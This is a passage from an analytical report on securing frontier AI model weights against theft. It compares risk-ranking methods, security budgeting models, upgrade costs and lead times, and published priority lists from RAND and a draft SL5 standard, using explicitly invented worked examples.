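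Giving fewer people access and removing unused software probably have similar advantages. The developer can count these fairly by adding a row to the map for unlisted routes, with a deliberately wide range. Its own tests can suggest a figure. If outside testers have reached their target ten times, three of them by a route missing from the map, unlisted routes may well account for roughly a third of the risk. States will find routes that testers don't, so the true share could easily be higher.

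### The dispute over intelligent attackers

After the attacks of September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted a formula from engineering in which risk is the product of threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the damage). In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that these three terms are poorly defined and often correlated, and that ignoring the correlations can reverse a ranking.

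*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) went further. Ezell and colleagues had defended the formula in 2010, claiming that a probability for a terrorist attack is no different in kind from one for an earthquake. Brown and Cox replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can read a risk assessment and respond to it. If an attacker sees the defender's ranking and avoids the attacks at the top, the ranking becomes wrong. If he trusts it and carries out the top-ranked attack, the ranking comes true however bad the reasoning was, and a random list would have been just as accurate.

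Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers also do research. In one example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a success would kill a million people if there were no defence. The defender can concentrate on one attack and cut its deaths by 900,000, or divide the defence and cut the deaths from either attack by 800,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, the formula assigns the whole defence to B, which saves 540,000 lives on average. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, dividing the defence saves an average of 576,000. If the attacker can't learn much beforehand, defending only against B is still the right choice, so the defender's best choice depends on what the attacker can learn.

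Their most awkward example for anyone with a table of past attacks concerns two kinds of attacker, elite and ordinary.

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B is easier for both kinds of attacker, and it looks harder in the bottom row only because the elite group has mostly used type A. A defender who has only that row will defend against type A. If the new defences push attackers towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

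The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress had requested, was less critical of the formula. According to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010), the review found that the framework seemed generally appropriate but its use was often deficient, while the department's work on natural disasters was mature. The National Research Council recommended that the department keep the framework, fully recognise how complex each term is for terrorism, and build up its social science expertise. It expressed risk as a *function* of threat, vulnerability and consequence, which allows them to be combined in ways other than multiplication.

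Ezell and Collins answered Brown and Cox in a letter, and Brown and Cox (2011) quote its main points in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell and Collins argued that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when estimating probabilities, that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale, and that Ezell's group had already identified the limitations in question. Brown and Cox responded that analysts can't account for what they don't know, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

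They are right about the counterexample, but it shows only that the formula can mislead and is little evidence of how often it does. Ezell and Collins have a fair point about scale too, although the border and grid models suggest that the alternatives can handle more than toy problems. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox accept that analysts could model what an attacker might learn, and write that the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment depends on how people do it.

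The criticism applies more strongly to DHS than to a developer protecting weights. DHS had to guess which of thousands of targets an attacker would choose, and Brown and Cox cite research in which experts predicted such decisions slightly worse than chance. A developer has one main target and would suffer much the same loss whichever route an attacker took. It mostly needs to estimate how likely a barrier is to hold against an attacker of a given ability, which is a more technical question. The problem shown in the table of elite and ordinary attackers is still serious for a developer, who could easily pool attack records in the same way. The developer should keep separate breach probabilities for each class of attacker, as RAND did with its scores.

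### Which comparisons hold up

Brown and Cox recommend robust decisions when the defender can't settle on one set of probabilities for the attacker. The defender considers all the plausible sets and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. A simple adaptation is to recalculate the ranking under each failed assumption and see which upgrades stay near the top.

| Gain from halving, in points | Base example | Shared login flaw | Attacker picks easiest route | Ten network attempts | Unlisted 20% route |
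|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound limit | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 15.3 | 2.0 |
| Weight interface | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.3 | 2.0 |
| First foothold | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 1.6 |
| Separation | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 1.6 |
| Any one on-site barrier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a willing insider | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| *Total probability of theft* | *5.9%* | *7.9%* | *4.0%* | *34.8%* | *24.7%* |

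The total ranges from 4% to 35%, so the developer shouldn't quote it as the chance of theft. The outbound limit ranks first or joint first in every column. As before, it never does worse than the foothold, because it also covers the insider route.

Even that comparison holds only if the new limit works against skilled attackers as well as beginners. In the previous section, the foothold ranked first because the route through the badge system bypassed the limit. The weight interface ties with the limit in most columns but falls to third if it shares a flaw with another barrier, which the developer can check before buying.

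It is less certain which upgrades to buy later. Once the risk from the network route has fallen to about the level of the other routes, the best choice depends on whether attackers can switch routes, and each upgrade may achieve nothing on its own. At that point, comparing whole packages of upgrades makes more sense than continuing down the list.

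## Cost, lead time and the published lists of priorities

The ranking so far does not include what each upgrade costs. An outbound limit that gains 2.4 points for $20 million may be a worse purchase than a fence that gains half a point for $500,000. To turn the ranking into a plan, the developer also needs prices, a budget and a rough estimate of how long each upgrade takes.

### Choosing under a fixed budget

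The obvious approach is to divide each upgrade's gain by its cost and buy from the top of the list until the money runs out. Suppose the invented developer has $10 million and can choose from four upgrades, also with invented prices, that each halve one breach probability.

| Upgrade | Price | Gain, in points | Gain per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and guards | $0.5 million | 0.5 | 0.95 |
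| Outbound limit | $5 million | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Weight interface | $5 million | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| First foothold | $6 million | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The fence offers the best value, so the developer buys it first, then the outbound limit. Together they lower the chance of theft by 2.9 points and leave $4.5 million, which isn't enough for either of the other two upgrades. If the developer had skipped the fence, it could have bought the outbound limit and the weight interface for exactly $10 million and lowered the chance of theft by 3.7 points.

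Buying upgrades in order of their ratio of gain to cost fails here because a developer can't buy part of a weight interface. The method works better when each upgrade costs little compared with the budget. Otherwise, the developer should compare whole bundles of upgrades and calculate each bundle's gain as a unit, because the gains from upgrades on the same attack route can't simply be added together. Four upgrades make 16 possible bundles and eight make 256, which a spreadsheet can handle. Forty make about a trillion, but optimisation software can usually find the best bundle without checking them all.

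Comparing bundles can also show whoever sets the budget what a slightly larger one would buy. If this developer had $10.5 million instead of $10 million, it could afford the fence as well as the other two and gain 4.2 points.

The prices have to include running costs. A guard post that costs $500,000 a year costs $2.5 million over five years, while a $500,000 fence mostly needs only repairs afterward.

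### The Gordon–Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model in 2002 for deciding how large the budget should be. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, calls it the canonical framework. A firm chooses the security spending *z* that minimises

total cost = L × S(z) + z

where *L* is the loss from a breach and *S(z)* is the probability of a breach after the firm has spent *z*. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

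The model assumes that the firm makes one decision for one period, knows the size of the loss, and cares only about average cost. Each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it, and no finite budget removes the risk completely. One family of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied has the form

S(z) = v × e^(−kz)

where *v* is the probability with no extra spending and *k* measures how effective the spending is. The best budget is then ln(kvL)/k, or zero if kvL is below 1. As a share of the expected loss *vL*, it is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

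Suppose a theft would cost the invented developer $1 billion, and each $10 million spent on security halves the chance of one. Without that spending, the expected loss is 5.9% of $1 billion, or $59 million. The best budget is about $20 million, which lowers the chance of theft to 1.4%. If each halving cost more than about $41 million, the best budget would be zero.

The best budget depends on whose losses count. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if a theft never becomes public, users and national security may suffer while the company sees no financial or reputational harm. If the loss to everyone were $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the best budget would be about $87 million. That is only about four times as much for a hundred times the loss, because each doubling of the loss justifies just one more halving of the risk. But a company that counted only its own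 $1 billion loss would still spend less than a quarter of what would be best for society.

The 37% ceiling doesn't always apply. If a single $40 million project would eliminate the $59 million expected loss, the developer should buy it, even though it costs 68% of that loss. The ceiling assumes that the first dollars spent do the most good, but half of such a project might achieve nothing. Minimising average cost also makes less sense when the loss could be catastrophic.

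The model also takes the firm's vulnerability as given. Choi drops this assumption, because a firm that uses AI more widely gives attackers more to attack and more to damage. In Choi's formula, the best security budget for a given level of AI capability rises in proportion to how widely the firm uses AI. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it began a company-wide security drive in April partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling access.

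### Costs in money, staff and research

Physical security is a small part of the cost of a data centre. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a guide from the Security Industry Association, puts it at 5% or less of the building budget, and sometimes under 1% when major companies build at scale. An older rule of thumb was 1–1.5%. The association represents companies that sell security equipment, so it has a reason to call these budgets too low, but the figures suggest that better physical protection is affordable. On a $10 billion site, raising the share from 1% to 2% would add $100 million, or 1%, to the total cost.

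Dunton reports that companies often cut security near the end of the design process and then pay for retrofits. They also reuse specifications from other kinds of building, and end up spending money on cameras that are supposed to recognise faces but are mounted 18 feet up, where they provide almost no benefit.

Slower research may cost an AI developer more than the equipment. Brundage argues that if fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute to the project, and that dividing up information leaves fewer people to notice and solve problems. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5, for example, would ban interactive coding in the enclaves that hold the weights, so researchers would have to get all their code tested and signed before it could run there.

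Anthropic has reported that during its security drive it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. If the 150 engineers spent three months on the drive and each cost $500,000 a year (both assumptions), their time cost about $19 million, not counting the cost of pausing features.

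Anthropic's later delay to its next model was probably more expensive. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company moved the start of training from November 2026 to January 2027 and reassigned more than 100 employees, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay a precaution and said he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Smaller research projects continued. The delay was also meant to make the models behave more reliably, so only part of its cost can be attributed to protecting weights.

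A developer could account for slower research by setting a second budget, in weeks. Suppose the outbound limit would delay the invented developer's research by three weeks, the weight interface would delay it by four, and the other two upgrades wouldn't delay it at all. If management will accept a delay of at most four weeks, the developer can't buy both the limit and the interface. The best bundle is now the fence and the outbound limit, the same pair that buying by ratio produced.

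### Upgrades that take years

Some upgrades start to work within weeks, while others need land, construction or new chips. RAND argued in 2024 that if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would require investments "starting today" that went well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. Dunton tells suppliers of new products to expect six to twelve months or more of reviews, pilots and integration tests before a data-centre operator adopts a product as standard.

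The developer should not always start the slowest project first. Suppose it can start only one large project a year. An outbound limit would take six months and gain 2.4 points. A new data hall would take three years and halve the risk on the on-site route, which at present would gain half a point. Whichever project starts second will be finished a year later, so the developer has to compare losing a year of the limit's protection soon with losing a year of the hall's protection in the fourth year. If the risks stay the same, the limit should come first, however long the hall takes to build.

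The answer can change if the risks are growing. Suppose states become more interested in the weights and the on-site route's chance of success rises from 1% to 8% by the fourth year, while the other routes stay the same. The hall's gain in that year would then be 3.9 points, so the developer should start it first, even though its gain today is only a fifth of the limit's. The two projects would be tied if the on-site route's chance of success rose to about 5% instead.

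Building work and network upgrades often won't compete, because construction firms and network engineers can work at the same time. In that case the developer should start both, and the lead time mainly determines the latest safe starting date. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. If a suitable building takes three years, one started in March 2026, when their draft appeared, would be ready in March 2029, but one started in January 2027 would miss the target because it wouldn't be ready until January 2030.

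Security features in AI chips take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a customer has to influence the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed. A developer that asks for a feature only when it needs it may have to wait for another generation of chips.

The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, without committing to it now. This flexibility can save a lot of money. Suppose a secure site costs $200 million, of which $20 million is early preparation, and there is a 30% chance that the developer will need it. Building everything now costs $200 million. Preparing now and building the rest only if necessary costs $74 million on average. But this works only if the developer can finish in time after learning that it needs the site. Building walls and vetting staff take far longer than six months,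 so well over a tenth of the spending would probably have to come first.

### What three published lists put first

In 2024 RAND named seven measures that frontier developers should prioritise. None was widely used, but RAND considered all seven feasible within a year. The table shows roughly how each would fit into a barrier model.

| RAND's 2024 priority | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Keep all copies of the weights on a few controlled, monitored systems | Removes routes, including some that nobody has listed |
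| Authorise fewer people | Lowers the chance of a willing insider |
| Harden interfaces against copying | Lowers a breach probability on the network and insider routes |
| Run an insider threat programme | Lowers the chance of a willing insider and may catch one in time |
| Use several layers of defence | Adds barriers, which help most if they don't fail together |
| Use confidential computing, which protects weights while chips are working on them | Lowers the breach probability of protected hardware |
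| Hire outside red teams | Has no direct gain, but improves the map and the estimates |

Much of this list would also rank highly under the model. The first and third measures protect several routes at once, and the second becomes more valuable as the number of people with access grows. Anthropic chose similar measures for its security drive. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. RAND's seven measures don't explicitly include a general limit on outbound traffic, although that limit ties for first place in the invented example.

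Ranking by gain would be most misleading for red-teaming. A test doesn't prevent theft by itself, so its gain is zero, but it can change what the developer buys. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the invented developer has an undiscovered route with a 10% chance of success, and that closing this route would cost as much as the outbound limit. With money for only one of the two and no test, the developer should buy the limit, which gains 2.4 points, because closing the possible route would gain only 1.9 points on average. If a reliable test first showed whether the route existed, the developer could close it if it did and buy the limit if it didn't. The average gain would then be 3.8 points, so the test would be worth about 1.4 points, more than the fence upgrade.

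Confidential computing shows the danger of ranking an upgrade before it is ready. An analyst who used its promised breach probability in 2024 would have ranked it too high. RAND had called it feasible within a year, but in early 2025 Brundage wrote that the available features didn't scale to full-size models and hadn't been tested enough against serious attackers. A year later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps, such as the reliance of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on a separate processor for some of their protection.

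RAND's August 2026 framework for SL3 has 262 controls, designed to address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects a developer to be able to introduce the controls in stages over six to twelve months, which works out at about five to ten a week. The framework is meant to complete a whole level of protection, so it does not single out the few best purchases.

The SL5 draft orders its measures by lead time. Thiergart and colleagues begin with buildings, hardware and the organisation's ability to vet and manage staff, because nobody can add these at short notice. They leave many quicker controls for later versions, so a measure's absence from the draft doesn't mean it is less valuable. A barrier model would support this order if it used the risks expected in 2029, but would rank much of the construction near the bottom if it used only this year's.

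The model would also give reason to question fixed requirements. For protected areas, the draft adopts the US government's alarm response times of five minutes if secret material is out in the open and fifteen if it is locked in approved containers. In the earlier data hall example, guards who took five minutes had a 90% chance of interrupting the intruder (assuming the times did not vary), but guards who took fifteen would always have been too late. The fifteen-minute rule makes sense only if the container delays the intruder for long enough, which the developer would have to check for a rack of running computers.

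### Why a complete set may beat a ranked subset

An attacker who can switch routes will use whichever one is still open. If five routes each have a 4% chance of success, the attacker's chance stays at 4% until all five are closed. A complete set of controls therefore works better against this kind of attacker than working down a list until the budget runs out.

A complete set also includes controls that a barrier model tends to leave out. For example, an inventory of computers doesn't stop an attacker by itself, but a developer without one can't be sure it has patched them all. If the estimated breach probabilities are poor, a ranking might also leave out an important control that a set based on many experts' experience would probably include. An outside auditor can check a fixed set more easily than a developer's private estimates.

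A published set of controls can include some that do little for a particular company, and a developer can install every control on the list badly. The developer also has to choose what order to install them in. Suppose the SL3 controls take a year to introduce at a steady pace, and a fifth of them provide 80% of the reduction in risk. A developer that introduces those controls first gets 80% of the full reduction on average over that year, while one that leaves them until last gets only 20%, even though both have the same protection by the end.

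For SL3, a developer could aim to complete all the upgrades and use the barrier model to decide which to do first. This works less well for SL5, because the developer may have to commit to an expensive building before finishing the cheaper upgrades.

### Whether defence against the strongest states is worth its cost

Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think AI developers can't stop sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He takes their case seriously, noting that Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Many important researchers at American AI companies aren't US citizens, so requiring security clearances for everyone could drive away the people who give those companies their lead. He also thinks a measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable for a company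 only a few months ahead of its rivals.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the value of a delay depends on how likely theft is, as a rough calculation shows. According to Mathur, Amodei says American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay gives up between 12% and 23% of that lead for certain. Assuming a theft would erase the whole lead and do no other harm, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points. The invented developer's total risk is only 5.9%, so on that assumption no delay of that length could be worthwhile. With ten attempts on the network route, however, the risk is about 35%, and the delay might well be justified.

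If the new defences last for three model generations, the delay amounts to two weeks per model, and the reduction needed to justify it falls to between 4 and 8 points for each. Stolen weights could also cause harm through misuse, which would justify a longer delay. But the reduction is uncertain against the strongest attackers. Someone who expects them to get in anyway would set it near zero, and then no plausible loss would justify the delay.

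Brundage argues that developers should protect a small number of valuable models very well instead of trying to protect everything. Like RAND, he thinks a restricted interface can let useful answers out without releasing the weights. He compares this to the private keys behind secure websites, which companies routinely keep safe even though billions of people depend on them. The comparison is encouraging, but a key is tiny and can stay in one specialised device, whereas thousands of chips may be using a model's weights at once.

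Guarding the weights still leaves a developer's research ideas exposed. Brundage expects it to be too costly to protect most of them, but points out that a rival needs computing hardware to use them. A developer therefore gains more from protecting the weights if export controls on chips keep that hardware scarce, because stolen ideas are then less of a substitute for stolen weights.

The cost also depends on what the model is for. The SL5 draft is aimed mainly at a company close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect much of such a model's value to come from work inside the company, so cutting it off from the outside world would sacrifice fewer sales. RAND's proposal for secure inference centres likewise limits the restrictions to a few sensitive uses. The same restrictions would be much harder to justify for an ordinary chatbot.

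Even an imperfect defence could be useful against states, because they can mount far more OC4 operations than OC5 ones. A developer that stops most OC4 attacks forces the state either to give up or to use one of its rare OC5 operations. The state might still do so for the world's most capable model, but perhaps not for every later model.

Governments and philanthropists could pay some of the cost. Brundage wants them to pay for research on confidential computing and for secure software that every developer can use. According to Gupta, the former US official Brianna Rosen told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic would need classified threat assessments and specialised expertise from the government. A classified assessment might show which attacks a state actually uses, so that a developer doesn't have to pay to defend against every possible attack.

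The competitive disadvantage of pausing is harder to spread across developers. When Anthropic weakened its safety pledge in early 2026, it cited a "collective action problem" in which other developers can carry on training if one pauses to add safety measures, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Anthropic delayed a training run later that year, which suggests that a leading company can tolerate a delay of at least six weeks on its own. A legal requirement for every American developer to meet the same security level would remove much of the disadvantage at home, but it wouldn't slow foreign rivals.
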